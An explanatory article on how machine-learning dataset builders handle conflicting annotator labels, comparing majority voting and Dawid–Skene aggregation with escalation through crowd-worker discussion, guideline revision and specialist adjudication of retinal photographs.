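# Sending contested training labels to discussion or expert review instead of averaging them

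## Why raters disagree, and what averaging does with it

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching labels to raw data so that engineers can use them to train or test a machine-learning system. A label may name the plant in a photograph, mark an online comment as toxic, or record which of two chatbot answers is better. The people or, often now, AI models that assign the labels are called raters, annotators or graders. Raters make mistakes and interpret the same example differently, so dataset builders commonly ask several of them to label each example without seeing one another's answers. An example is contested when its labels conflict.

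Most training methods expect one label per example. Aggregation combines the raters' labels into one by rule or formula, and the result doesn't show that they disagreed. Escalation treats disagreement as a warning and sends the example to a slower or more expensive review: a discussion among the raters, a specialist, a debate, or a second look at the instructions. Whether this is worth the extra effort depends largely on why the raters disagreed.

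### Combining the labels

A majority vote selects the label that most raters chose. Ratings on a numerical scale are usually combined by taking their mean. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) calls both methods "averaging", and both have the drawback of keeping a single value and losing the spread. For example, offensiveness scores of 1, 1 and 7 average to 3, a score that no rater gave.

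Both rules also count every rater equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dropped that assumption. Their problem came from medicine: patient records contain errors, and often nobody has the true answers against which to score the clinicians. Their method estimates the true answers and each rater's habits of error together. It can start from the majority vote as a rough guess at the truth. From that guess it computes a confusion matrix for each rater, a table of how often the rater gives each label when the true label is A, when it is B, and so on. The tables yield a better guess at the truth, which yields better tables, and the computer repeats the two steps until the numbers settle. For any one example, the probability that label c is the true one is proportional to

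(overall frequency of c) × (chance that rater 1 would give the label they gave if c were true) × (the same for rater 2) × …

In *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise (Part II)*, a lecture at Brandeis University, Zhao (2026) gives an example in which the majority label is probably wrong. An expert labels a text positive, while a rater who overuses "negative" and another who guesses at random both label it negative. The expert picks "positive" for 92% of truly positive texts and only 4% of the others, while the second rater picks "negative" for half of the positive texts. Positive texts make up 45% of the collection, so the score for "positive" is 0.45 × 0.92 × 0.50 × 0.33 = 0.068, compared with 0.003 for "negative" and 0.002 for "neutral". This gives "positive" a probability of 93%, despite the two votes against it. In a simulation with 80 texts, this method got 78.8% of labels right,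 compared with 71.2% for majority vote. The gain shrank to about one percentage point when a decent rater replaced the guesser.

Dataset builders rarely do this. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Among the papers that had several labels to reconcile, 34% reported majority voting and 14% reported manual adjudication, in which a skilled annotator inspects each example and settles its label. About 8% voted first, then called in extra workers or experts to break ties. Two papers used Dawid–Skene. But 46% did not make clear how they combined their labels, so the true shares could all be much higher. The sample also ends in November 2022, before AI raters became common. It comes from leading conferences, so it probably overstates the quality of the field's practices.

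### Five causes and their remedies

A split vote looks the same on a spreadsheet whatever produced it. The causes differ, though, and so do the repairs.

| Cause | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A tired rater labels by keyword without reading the sentence | Another independent label; feedback, retraining or removal of the rater |
| Missing context | A comment contains a slur that some communities have reclaimed, and the author is unknown | Finding the context, or dropping the example |
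| Unclear guidelines | In "Berlin decided …", the name could count as a place or as an organisation | A new rule in the guidelines, then relabelling |
| Lack of expertise | A faint sign of disease in a scan, which most raters overlook | A specialist, or training |
| Different values | A joke that offends some readers and amuses others | A decision about whose judgement the label should represent |

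The slur and the Berlin sentence come from *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026). Unclear guidelines and lack of expertise are easy to confuse, and *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) offers a test for telling them apart. If even an expert would not know how to label an example, the guidelines are unclear about that example, and a specialist asked to label it would only be guessing.

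In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) draw up a similar list of causes from 132 publications and ten interviews with researchers who had run or done annotation work, and they add the rater's identity. For example, if a study is meant to collect human preferences, an AI-written label is bad however sensible it looks. They recommend tighter instructions when raters differ in their values, which makes sense if the builder has a definition in mind and failed to write it down, but less sense if the builder wants to know what people think.

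The mix of causes varies widely between datasets. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) attributes 10.5% of disagreements over how to label names in text to annotator error in one collection and 67.2% in another. Much of the remainder came from changes between versions of the guidelines. For offensive language, by contrast, the review *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites work by Sandri and colleagues in which subjective opinion was the dominant cause. No single remedy can therefore be the default, and someone has to identify why raters disagree in each dataset.

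Harvey and colleagues suggest two inexpensive ways to find out why raters disagree. The first is to give the same rater the same example again after an interval. A rater who repeats the label probably holds a view, and one who changes it was probably guessing. Of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research, only 56 report doing this. The second is to add a "cannot be labelled" button, which separates gaps in the data from gaps in the instructions.

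Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, use the ratings themselves to distinguish uncertainty from disagreement. Their raters mark a range of acceptable scores instead of a single point. Wide ranges mean that individuals are unsure, so the example gets more context. Narrow ranges in different places mean that raters are sure but disagree, so they discuss their reasons and propose a new guideline. Chen and Zhang tested this on 50 word pairs, rated for similarity, and 50 Wikipedia comments, rated for toxicity. Among the most ambiguous tenth of examples, context cut the measure of uncertainty by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Among the most disputed tenth, the new guidelines cut disagreement by 22.2% and 11.2%. Adding context to every example, whether or not it was needed, raised disagreement slightly, by 2.06% and 3.54%. This is plausible, because a reader who learns what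 a comment was replying to may become surer of a view that others reject. A tenth of 50 is five examples, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Misdiagnosing disagreement can also hurt the raters. Harvey and colleagues describe research by Zhang and colleagues on managers who treated all low agreement as a sign of bad work and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, even though disagreement on that scale more likely came from unclear instructions or unanswerable examples.

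### From a split vote to a final label

Systems that escalate differ in their details, but most follow the same course:

1. Several raters label each example independently.
2. A trigger, meaning some measured condition such as a split vote, picks out the contested examples. The rest keep the label on which the raters agreed.
3. A reviewer, a panel or the raters themselves look at each contested example again.
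4. Their decision becomes the final label, or the builders drop the example or record that it has no single label.
5. The reasons for the conflict go back into the guidelines and into the raters' training before the next batch.

The last step is the easiest to skip. Klie and colleagues recommend labeling in batches and using the conflicts in each batch to improve the next, and found that 22% of papers with human annotators reported working this way. If the guidelines change, the builders may also have to relabel earlier batches, which is one reason to find problems early.

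*Improving Human-Labeled Data through Dynamic Automatic Conflict Resolution* (Sun, Kotek and colleagues, 2020) describes a study at Apple in which raters sorted 60,000 voice assistant requests into more than 60 categories, such as "time", "flight" or "math". Each request got at least three labels, and contested requests went to more raters, one at a time, until there was a majority or the request had nine labels. Requests received 3.74 labels on average. After nine labels, 5% of requests still had no majority. These conflicts were concentrated in a few pairs of categories, whereas careless errors would have been more spread out. The team attributed the conflicts partly to overlapping categories and partly to requests that were inherently ambiguous. It redefined the overlapping categories and retrained the raters, but did not expect any effort to resolve the ambiguous requests.

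Sun and colleagues also compared labeling strategies in a simulation of 10,000 requests. Two raters per request, with an expert resolving every conflict, reached 94.0% accuracy and used 23,382 labels. Five raters per request reached 93.4% and used 50,000.

### The arithmetic of three raters

A small case shows most clearly why a split between raters should be such a good guide to error. Suppose three raters choose between two labels, each rater is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

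| Raters who are right | Share of examples | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.8³ = 51.2% | Right |
| Two | 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% | Right |
| One | 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 9.6% | Wrong |
| None | 0.2³ = 0.8% | Wrong |

The majority is right on 51.2% + 38.4% = 89.6% of examples, up from 80% for a single rater, but its accuracy depends on whether the raters agree. They are unanimous on 52% of examples, and 98.5% of those labels are right (51.2 ÷ 52). On the other 48% the vote splits two to one, and the majority is right only 80% of the time (38.4 ÷ 48), no better than one rater working alone. Whatever the raters' accuracy, two opposite votes from equally good raters cancel out, so the remaining vote decides the label. Dawid–Skene weighting doesn't help, because it gives three equally reliable raters equal weights.

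The splits therefore account for 9.6 of the 10.4 percentage points of error, or 92% of the mistakes. If a reviewer decides every split and gets 95% of them right, accuracy rises to 51.2% + 0.95 × 48% = 96.8%. Matching that by voting alone would take seven raters on every example.

However, the 95% has to be the reviewer's accuracy on the splits, and a reviewer who is right on 80% of them adds nothing. Contested examples tend to be hard, so an expert who is right 95% of the time in general may do much worse on them.

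### When raters make the same mistake

The calculation needs two assumptions: that the raters' errors are independent, and that a right answer exists.

Suppose the guidelines contain a badly worded rule, and each rater is right only 30% of the time on the examples it affects. By the same formula, the majority is right on 0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 21.6% of them, which is worse than a single rater. Disagreement is also a poor trigger for review here, because all three raters agree on the wrong label in 34.3% of these cases, so nothing flags them. Even a perfect reviewer of the split votes could raise accuracy only to 65.7%. If such examples make up a tenth of a dataset and the rest behaves as before, the error rate among unanimous labels rises from 1.5% to about 8%.

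A mistake that all raters make together is a shared error. AI raters are prone to them, as Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found with nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The reference standard, meaning the label that counts as correct, was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli measured the panel's independence with a formula from survey statistics:

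effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above about 2.6.

Disagreement still helped locate errors in Kohli's data. Unanimous labels were right 90.9% of the time and contested ones 63.1%, so the contested labels held about nine tenths of the panel's errors. But they made up 68% of all the examples, which is a lot to review. Unanimous labels were also wrong far more often than they would have been if judges of this quality had erred independently, at 9.1% instead of about 0.02%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, and on 29 of those they chose the same wrong label, so sending only split votes to review would have missed those 29. Dawid–Skene scored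 70.7%, slightly below the plain majority's 72.0%. The method estimates raters' reliability largely from how well they agree with one another, so raters who make the same errors appear reliable. Human experts share errors too, and this has been measured in breast screening.

Agreement can mislead the people who audit a dataset in the same way. Sun and colleagues propose estimating accuracy without a reference standard by labelling everything twice and taking the square root of the share of items whose labels match, so 81% matching implies 90% accuracy. The estimate assumes that raters have no systematic confusions, but Apple's own project found clusters of them. It is safer to have someone inspect a sample of the finished labels, including unanimous ones. Klie and colleagues recommend a sample of at least 500 and found that the median was 200. They cite TACRED, a dataset of relations between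 people and organisations, whose builders inspected 300 examples and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%. A later team checked the whole dataset and found an error rate of 23.9%.

### When there may be no right answer

Kohli's reference standard was itself a vote by the 100 people, who were divided on many of the pairs. Some of the panel's "errors" are therefore readings that a minority of humans share. Fleisig and colleagues argue that such disagreement is common, and not only in matters of taste. Sometimes the instructions leave the question open, and sometimes people who understand the task still differ. A rule can resolve the first kind of disagreement. For example, "Berlin" has a correct label once the guidelines specify how to treat a city's name that stands for its government. But when people understand the task and still differ over which jokes are offensive, a rule only records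 the opinion of whoever wrote it.

Averaging has a predictable bias here because it often outvotes the same people. A rater from the community a joke targets may know more about it than the other raters and still lose two to one. Fleisig and colleagues cite work by Prabhakaran and colleagues in which aggregated labels agreed disproportionately with white annotators. Escalation has a related problem, since a reviewer can be right on 95% of the splits only if they have right answers. Otherwise, review replaces the majority's opinion with the reviewer's, which is why some builders keep the whole spread of labels instead.

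## Crowd workers who discuss their disagreements

Reviewers who can judge contested examples correctly are often too expensive. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers, and seven said that limits such as cost and time kept them from using experts regularly. It would be cheaper if the raters could settle their disagreements among themselves. The main experiments on this used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where businesses and researchers pay members of the public, known as crowd workers, a few cents per small task.

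Crowd workers normally label alone, which keeps one person's mistake from spreading to the others. But a worker who notices what everyone else missed can't tell them, and is outvoted. *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) cites psychological research in which groups outperformed their most knowledgeable member, and small groups that talked did better than the pooled answers of a crowd.

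### One written counter-argument

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked crowd workers whether a sentence shows that a person lived in a place. Under the task's rules, a national politician counts as living in the country, but someone who works in a city doesn't count as living there, and workers must ignore anything they know from outside the sentence. One sentence mentioned Bush and "his secretary of state" in connection with the United States. The right answer is yes, because a man with a secretary of state must be the president, who counts as living in the country he leads.

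In MicroTalk, a worker first answers the question. If nobody has defended that answer, the worker writes a short justification. If someone has already defended the opposite answer, the worker reads that argument and may switch answers. The software stores the arguments, so workers don't have to be online at the same time.

In an experiment by Drapeau and colleagues, 51 workers who only answered the questions got 59% right. Another 116 workers, who also justified every answer and read an opposing argument, got 71% right. More than half of that gain appeared before the second group read any opposing arguments, since their initial answers were already 66% right. The researchers could not rule out that the two groups ended up with different kinds of workers.

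Arguments also persuaded people of wrong answers. In an early prototype, almost as many workers abandoned the right answer after reading a bad argument as adopted it after reading a sound one. When the researchers wrote the arguments, workers changed 46% of their answers instead of 20%, but the changes were no more likely to be toward the right answer. To address this, the team kept only workers whose justifications scored as complex on a readability formula. These "discerning workers" improved their accuracy from 63% to 78% after reconsidering.

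Paying workers to justify and reconsider their answers uses money that could have bought more votes, so the team simulated the methods at equal budgets. Each task cost $0.05. With up to $1.20 per question, MicroTalk with discerning workers reached 84% accuracy. Plain majority voting reached 58%, and weighting the votes by estimated reliability, as Dawid and Skene proposed, reached 64%. Extra votes stopped helping after three or four workers because most people were wrong on many of these questions.

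The team had picked the 20 sentences because earlier workers did badly on them, so the gap would probably be much smaller on an ordinary dataset. The right answer to all 20 was yes, so anything that made workers more likely to answer yes would have raised their measured accuracy.

### Live discussion

Workers can't adapt a stored argument to the particular mistake its reader made, so *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) put pairs of workers who disagreed into a live chat. A worker could later discuss the same question with a different partner, so one person's correct answer could spread to others.

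To prepare the workers, they rewrote the rules as five short ones with names that workers could cite in the chat, set a quiz, and had workers practise picking the best justification from a list. They also tried MicroTalk's readability filter in a pilot, but dropped it because it excluded many workers without improving the quality of the work.

On 23 sentences, mostly from MicroTalk, live discussion in Cicero raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points. A rebuilt version of MicroTalk raised it by 6.8 points, close to the 5 points gained from reading a counter-argument in the original MicroTalk experiment. The comparison had 38 workers in the Cicero condition and 12 in the MicroTalk condition. A discussion took 225 seconds of a worker's time on average and paid $0.50, whereas reading one counter-argument took 14 seconds and paid $0.05. When the workers' answers were combined,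 Cicero was still about five points more accurate than MicroTalk, whose accuracy had stopped rising with extra spending.

Live chat also works for questions with many possible answers, where a written justification would have to refute every alternative in advance. Chen and colleagues tested this with a word puzzle based on the board game Codenames, which had seven to ten candidate answers per question. Twelve workers' accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% after discussion, or 83 of 84 answers across seven puzzles. The study had no comparison group, and workers earned an extra $0.25 for having the right answer at the end of a discussion.

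Discussion seems to help mostly with the example being discussed. In the transcripts, workers who changed their minds about a sentence had been convinced by an argument 79% of the time and had learned something about the rules 18% of the time. On later, new sentences, workers who had chatted scored 73.9%, compared with 69.3% for those who had read counter-arguments and 66.7% for those who had done neither. These differences were not statistically significant.

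### Was it the discussion that helped?

People might improve just by looking at a question again, or by learning that others disagree. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tested both possibilities. Their main experiment had 316 workers and two tasks. In the sarcasm task, workers judged 40 short Amazon reviews on which earlier raters had split three to two. The relation task used 40 of MicroTalk's sentences about people and places. The work took place in four stages, an hour apart:

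1. Each worker labelled ten texts alone, highlighted the evidence and predicted whether others would agree.
2. The software formed groups of three with exactly one dissenter. Each member explained their label in a group chat.
3. The group came back for a second round of chat. Each member then privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable".
4. Members saw one another's final choices and said why they thought the group had or hadn't agreed.

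Workers with fewer than ten disputes to discuss got more texts to label as filler. Without this extra work, a worker could have saved effort by guessing the others' answers and matching them from the start.

Workers earned $1 for each stage and another $2 for finishing all four, which took about an hour. The researchers also offered a $0.50 bonus for each dispute in which the whole group chose the correct answer. Few examples had a known answer, so they ended up paying the bonus to every group that agreed on one of the two labels. The bonus gave workers some reason to agree, although "irresolvable" could also count as a correct answer.

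Workers had to return each hour, and only 78.2% completed all four stages, with 13.2% leaving after the first. The researchers discarded 110 of the 418 groups because too few members remained or the dissenter had left. Of the 308 groups they kept, 102 had lost a member, leaving one person on each side.

To isolate the effect of discussion, the researchers had 24 other workers reconsider their labels without any new information. Another 26 saw how their group had voted and reconsidered without talking. Labels from workers who discussed the sentences were significantly more accurate than those from either of these groups, and more accurate than workers' initial labels. The initial labels and those from the two groups that didn't talk did not differ detectably in accuracy. So workers may gain little from learning only that others disagree, and need to hear their reasons.

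This is the best evidence that discussion itself helps, but there isn't much of it. Only 25 sentences had known answers, and the reported statistics imply 119 worker scores across all four conditions. The scores also left out every label that a worker had changed to "irresolvable". If workers gave up on sentences they would otherwise have got wrong, the scores would overstate how much discussion helped. The sentences came from MicroTalk's collection, as most of Cicero's did, so all three experiments tested discussion on largely the same material.

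The control group of 24 was probably too small to detect a modest benefit from a second look. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) showed people their own earlier answers to 709 multiple-choice maths questions and let them revise, without discussion or new information. Average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. When people guessed the ratings that accompanied film reviews, a second look cut their error by about 18%. Five language models in the same experiment gained almost nothing on the maths questions and got worse on the reviews.

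Labels can also change a good deal without discussion. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) reports that when an annotator regraded 232 camera images for visibility after three months, 54% of the labels changed, though mostly to a neighbouring grade.

That makes before-and-after comparisons hard to interpret. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), five graduate students labelled arguments in contributions to French citizen consultations, and four of them met after a third of the work to discuss difficulties and disputed cases. Average accuracy at identifying types of argument rose from 0.64 to 0.66, and the median rose from 0.63 to 0.77. But every annotator had also had more practice by then, and no comparison group worked without a meeting. The 32-point gain on Cicero's word puzzles is harder to attribute to a second look alone, since it is several times the gain Tao and colleagues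 found from one.

### Resolvable and irresolvable disagreement

Schaekermann and colleagues counted a dispute as resolved if every member of the group ended up choosing the same one of the two labels. Disputes were less likely to be resolved when workers gave any of three explanations for their disagreement: the case was subjective, the definition was fuzzy, or the evidence was contradictory. Other things being equal, if everyone in a group called a case subjective, the odds of resolving it were about a ninth of those in a group where nobody did. For a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence, the ratio was just under a quarter.

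However, workers gave these explanations after the discussion, and people who have just failed to agree may decide that the question was subjective. This makes the explanations a weaker guide to which examples are worth discussing. Workers' views also changed. In the relation task, 49% expected missing context to cause disagreement, but only 24% still blamed it afterwards.

The type of task was also a poor guide to which disputes could be resolved. Workers disagreed more about sarcasm than about where people had lived, but groups resolved their sarcasm disputes at least as often. Some of these disputes ended as soon as someone reread the review and saw that all of it was a joke. In others, workers concluded that people understand sarcasm differently. A project that treated all sarcasm disputes as matters of opinion would miss the ones that rereading can settle.

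Whether a dispute gets resolved also depends on the group. The odds of resolving a dispute were about half as high in groups of three as in groups of two, perhaps because coordinating three people is harder. Groups whose members wrote similar amounts were also less likely to agree, and any agreement they reached was less likely to be correct. This surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that discussion works best when one person knows the answer and explains it to the others.

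That would fit the most worrying result, which is that groups were more likely to agree on the wrong label when members said a case needed expertise. Discussion can't supply knowledge that no member has. If the group agrees anyway, the mistake is harder to find because there is no longer a visible disagreement. The estimate only just reached statistical significance, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the result supports sending such cases to a specialist.

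Researchers still separate resolvable from irresolvable disagreement, though not always by discussion. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) revised its guidelines using about 50 trial examples, then had five people label each remaining example and treated any disagreement as genuine. As support, it reports that all five people chose different labels only about 1% of the time. This makes random guessing unlikely, but it doesn't rule out unclear guidelines, because a rule with two plausible readings would split the raters between two labels.

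More thought can also increase disagreement. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), researchers asked some raters to draw on their own experience when judging how harmful a text was. The entropy of the labels per item, which is higher when raters' answers vary more, rose from 1.88 to 2.05 bits. If raters have different experiences, a discussion that ends in agreement may leave out some of what they knew.

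### Does the majority simply win?

Groupthink is the tendency of members to go along with the group and keep their doubts to themselves. If it were common, discussion would usually produce the same label as a majority vote, but take longer and cost more. Schaekermann and colleagues concluded that their design discouraged groupthink. In 136 disputes that began with two workers against one, they compared how often the group adopted the majority's label with how often it did anything else, and found no significant difference (p = 0.44). That p-value corresponds to a split of roughly 73 to 63, in one direction or the other.

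However, "anything else" includes disputes that nobody resolved. Suppose that 50% of groups adopt the majority's label, 45% remain divided and 5% adopt the dissenter's label. The test would show no difference, even though the majority won in ten out of eleven groups that reached agreement. The test therefore can't show how often dissenters persuaded anyone. That number would also have to be checked against the right answers, because a majority can win by being right.

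Agreement after a discussion doesn't show that raters would agree if they worked separately. *DeliChess* (2026) trained 12 annotators to label chat messages from groups solving chess puzzles. Their average agreement with the reference labels rose from 65.4% to 92.3% after they saw those labels and revised their own. The paper warns against treating the higher figure as a measure of independent reliability. The same caution applies to agreement among raters who have just persuaded one another.

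### Deciding what to discuss

Discussion is slow, and some disputes need something else. Chen (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd*, treats Cicero as a remedy specifically for disagreement and pairs it with Judgment Sieve, a system for deciding when to use discussion. In Judgment Sieve, each rater marks a range of acceptable scores, and Chen and Zhang calculate two numbers from these ranges.

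Ambiguity is the average width of the ranges. Disagreement is harder to measure, because wide ranges overlap by chance. For each pair of raters, Chen and Zhang take the share of one rater's range that the other's covers, and subtract the share they would expect if the other range were placed at random. They average the results across raters and reverse the sign, so that a higher number means more disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 1, two raters might produce these results:

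| Rater A | Rater B | Ambiguity | Disagreement | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.2 | −0.8 | None |
| 0.1–0.9 | 0.1–0.9 | 0.8 | −0.2 | More context |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.2 | +0.2 | Discussion |

Examples in the top 10% for ambiguity get more context. Any others in the top 10% for disagreement go to discussion. Ambiguity comes first because people can't usefully argue about a comment if they don't know what it was replying to.

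Unlike in Cicero, groups of two or three discuss their disagreements in order to write a general guideline that would settle similar cases. New raters then label the examples with the guidelines in front of them. One group decided that opposites such as "light" and "dark" count as similar words. Another decided that criticism of policies, as opposed to people, isn't toxic. An earlier system, Revolt, also used crowd workers' disagreements to clarify the categories.

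Among the 10% of examples with the highest scores, each remedy reduced the problem it was meant for. Examples chosen for extreme scores tend to look less extreme when new people rate them, so some of this drop might have happened anyway. But mismatched remedies, such as new guidelines for an ambiguous example, produced no significant drop in the same examples, which suggests the matching remedy helped.

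The remedies worked less well when applied to every example. Adding context to every example reduced ambiguity, and the slight rise in disagreement didn't meet the researchers' threshold for significance. Some of the added confusion was legitimate, as when a sentence about a river bank made the pair "bank" and "money" more ambiguous. Applying the new guidelines to every example had no significant benefit and made the most disputed word pairs more ambiguous.

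Chen and Zhang then simulated the whole system, with each example getting at most one remedy. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant. At least 80% of the examples received no remedy, so a large average effect was unlikely. The evidence for Judgment Sieve therefore comes from a handful of examples in each task. It shows that raters became surer and more consistent, but the experiment didn't measure whether they were right. For example, a guideline that makes everyone call opposites similar will reduce disagreement even if the dataset's builder wanted them called different.

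### Crowd workers today

The crowd workers in these experiments cost less than experts, but AI models can now be used for the same work. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers gave 165 crowd workers text-labelling tasks from 14 published papers. Like other people and models, the crowd workers disagreed more on ambiguous texts, but their labels matched human coders' labels less closely than language models' labels did. A project may therefore need a reason other than price to use crowd workers, such as wanting to know what members of the public think.

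Models can also discuss contested examples. Discussion among models reduced error in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), but in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), models agreed on a logic problem more readily than people did.

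## Eye specialists who adjudicate retinal photographs

Disputes over medical images have to go to specialists who can read them, but they disagree too. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) cite work on tuberculosis in which radiologists disagreed with colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time.

Researchers have studied ways of settling such disputes in detail for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to blood vessels in the retina, at the back of the eye. The disease can cause blindness, but doctors can treat it if they catch it early. Screening programmes photograph patients' retinas, and graders commonly place each photograph on a five-step scale:

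| Grade | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| None | No visible damage |
| Mild | Only microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that look like red dots |
| Moderate | More than microaneurysms, such as small haemorrhages (bleeds), but less than severe disease |
| Severe | Widespread haemorrhages or clearly abnormal vessels |
| Proliferative | Fragile new vessels, or bleeding into the eye |

Patients with moderate or worse disease need to see a specialist. The most harmful mistake is to grade one of them as mild or healthy, because the disease may then go untreated.

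### Three ways to settle a grade

The simplest method is a majority vote among three or more graders. With five grades available, three graders can all choose differently.

*Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, a study of 1,001 eyes, excluded any eye that received three different grades. This removes some of the hardest cases, so a model may perform better on the test than it would in a clinic.

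Another method is to have a senior arbiter settle disagreements. For *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes in Alexandria*, three ophthalmologists graded each photograph, and a consultant with at least 14 years' experience decided whenever they disagreed. England's screening programme uses a hierarchy of up to three graders, according to the trade magazine Retinal Physician, and breast screening has similar arrangements. The most expensive method is for the graders to discuss each disagreement until they all accept one grade.

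*Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (Domalpally, Trane and colleagues, 2018) compared voting, a senior arbiter and a single reader on 129 eyes, using a finer 12-step scale. The team ran each method twice and measured how well the two sets of grades agreed using weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large gaps more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and all three methods scored above 0.8. Voting scored highest but left 11% of eyes ungradable, compared with 1.5% for the other two, so the team recommended the arbiter. The team didn't test discussion, and a method that repeats the same mistakes can still score well on this measure.

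### What the majority vote missed

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, did compare voting with discussion. Their study appeared in the journal *Ophthalmology* in 2018. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 photographs from EyePACS, a provider of remote eye screening. They then met in person and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. For the 1,813 photographs that were clear enough to grade fully, this is how the majority of their initial grades compared with their consensus:

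| Consensus grade | Photographs | Majority too low | Majority the same | Majority too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,478 | – | 1,469 | 9 |
| Mild | 125 | 58 | 62 | 5 |
| Moderate | 144 | 25 | 118 | 1 |
| Severe | 50 | 13 | 36 | 1 |
| Proliferative | 16 | 1 | 15 | – |

The consensus was that 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. The majority had called 22 of them healthy and three mild, so it missed 25, or 11.9%. Each specialist alone had missed between 18% and 26%. The majority wrongly put only 10 of the other 1,603 photographs in the moderate-or-worse range.

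Discussion changed 113 of the majority's grades, 97 of them upward. The usual mistake was to overlook something small, which one specialist can point out to the others. These specialists clearly didn't just adopt the majority's view, though the crowd experiments couldn't show how often a dissenter persuades a group.

The same three people produced the consensus, so the 11.9% measures how much they revised their own vote, not how often they were wrong about the patient. They would never have discussed an error they all made, such as overlooking the same haemorrhage, so the true share of missed cases could be higher.

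Disagreement is still a useful trigger for review in eye screening, because graders tend to agree about healthy eyes and disagree about diseased ones. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three Polish specialists with no special training in grading assessed photographs from 335 screening visits. They agreed completely on 110 patients, 98% of whom had no retinopathy. They agreed on the severity for only two of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild, so reviewing every disagreement would have included the other 34.

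### Red dots, dust and definitions

Krause and colleagues also had three general ophthalmologists grade the same photographs. Their majority differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 photographs, and a retina specialist looked at each one to find the likely cause. The most common were:

- missed microaneurysms, in 69 cases (36%);
- artefacts, such as marks from a faulty lens, in 39 cases (20%);
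- confusion between a microaneurysm and a haemorrhage, in 30 cases (16%).

The first two causes pushed grades in opposite directions. Missing a microaneurysm nearly always made the grade too low, whereas confusion over artefacts made it too high in 33 of 39 cases, usually because the ophthalmologists had mistaken an artefact for a sign of disease. A general instruction to be more careful, or more willing to report disease, wouldn't fix both.

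The specialists dealt with artefacts efficiently in their discussions. A lens defect leaves the same mark on many photographs, so graders who have identified it once can recognise it again.

The meetings also exposed gaps in the definitions. The specialists had all learned the same scale, but they drew the lines between grades in different places. They agreed on more precise definitions that stayed within the traditional ones, and their initial disagreements became less frequent. Counting only corrected grades therefore understates the value of discussion, which also improves later independent grades. The specialists said that they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in a clinic, so a competent doctor may score poorly against their consensus.

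### Spending the expensive labels on tuning

Paying specialists to adjudicate a large training set is too expensive, so Krause and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, trained their model on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades from ophthalmologists or EyePACS graders. Many of these labels were crude. For example, EyePACS gave one grade to each eye, and the team copied it to every photograph of that eye, even though some views might not show the damage.

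The team reserved adjudicated grades for a tuning set of 3,737 photographs and for the final test. Engineers use a tuning set to choose between versions of the model, for example with different image sizes or learning rates, rather than to teach it to recognise disease. The tuning set was only 0.22% as large as the training set, but mistakes in it can do disproportionate harm because they may lead engineers to choose the wrong model. A model can still learn from a million imperfect training labels if the errors don't form a pattern.

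The choice of labels affected whether larger images appeared to improve the models. A microaneurysm may fill a single pixel in a 299 × 299 image, the size an earlier Google model used, but it covers about three pixels in each direction at 779 × 779. Larger images had no clear effect on the detection of mild or worse disease when the team scored models against the specialists' majority vote, but they raised the AUC from 0.930 to 0.986 when it used the consensus. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.) This is probably because the majority often missed microaneurysms, so a model that correctly found them was marked wrong.

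The study's main result doesn't show how much adjudication contributed. For moderate or worse disease, the AUC rose from 0.942 for the earlier model to 0.986 for the new one. But besides tuning on adjudicated grades, the new model had larger images, more training data, a newer architecture, a wider search for good settings and five grades to predict. Larger images alone raised the earlier model's AUC to 0.960. The team didn't report a version of the new model tuned on majority grades for comparison. They also didn't test whether adjudicated grades would make better training data.

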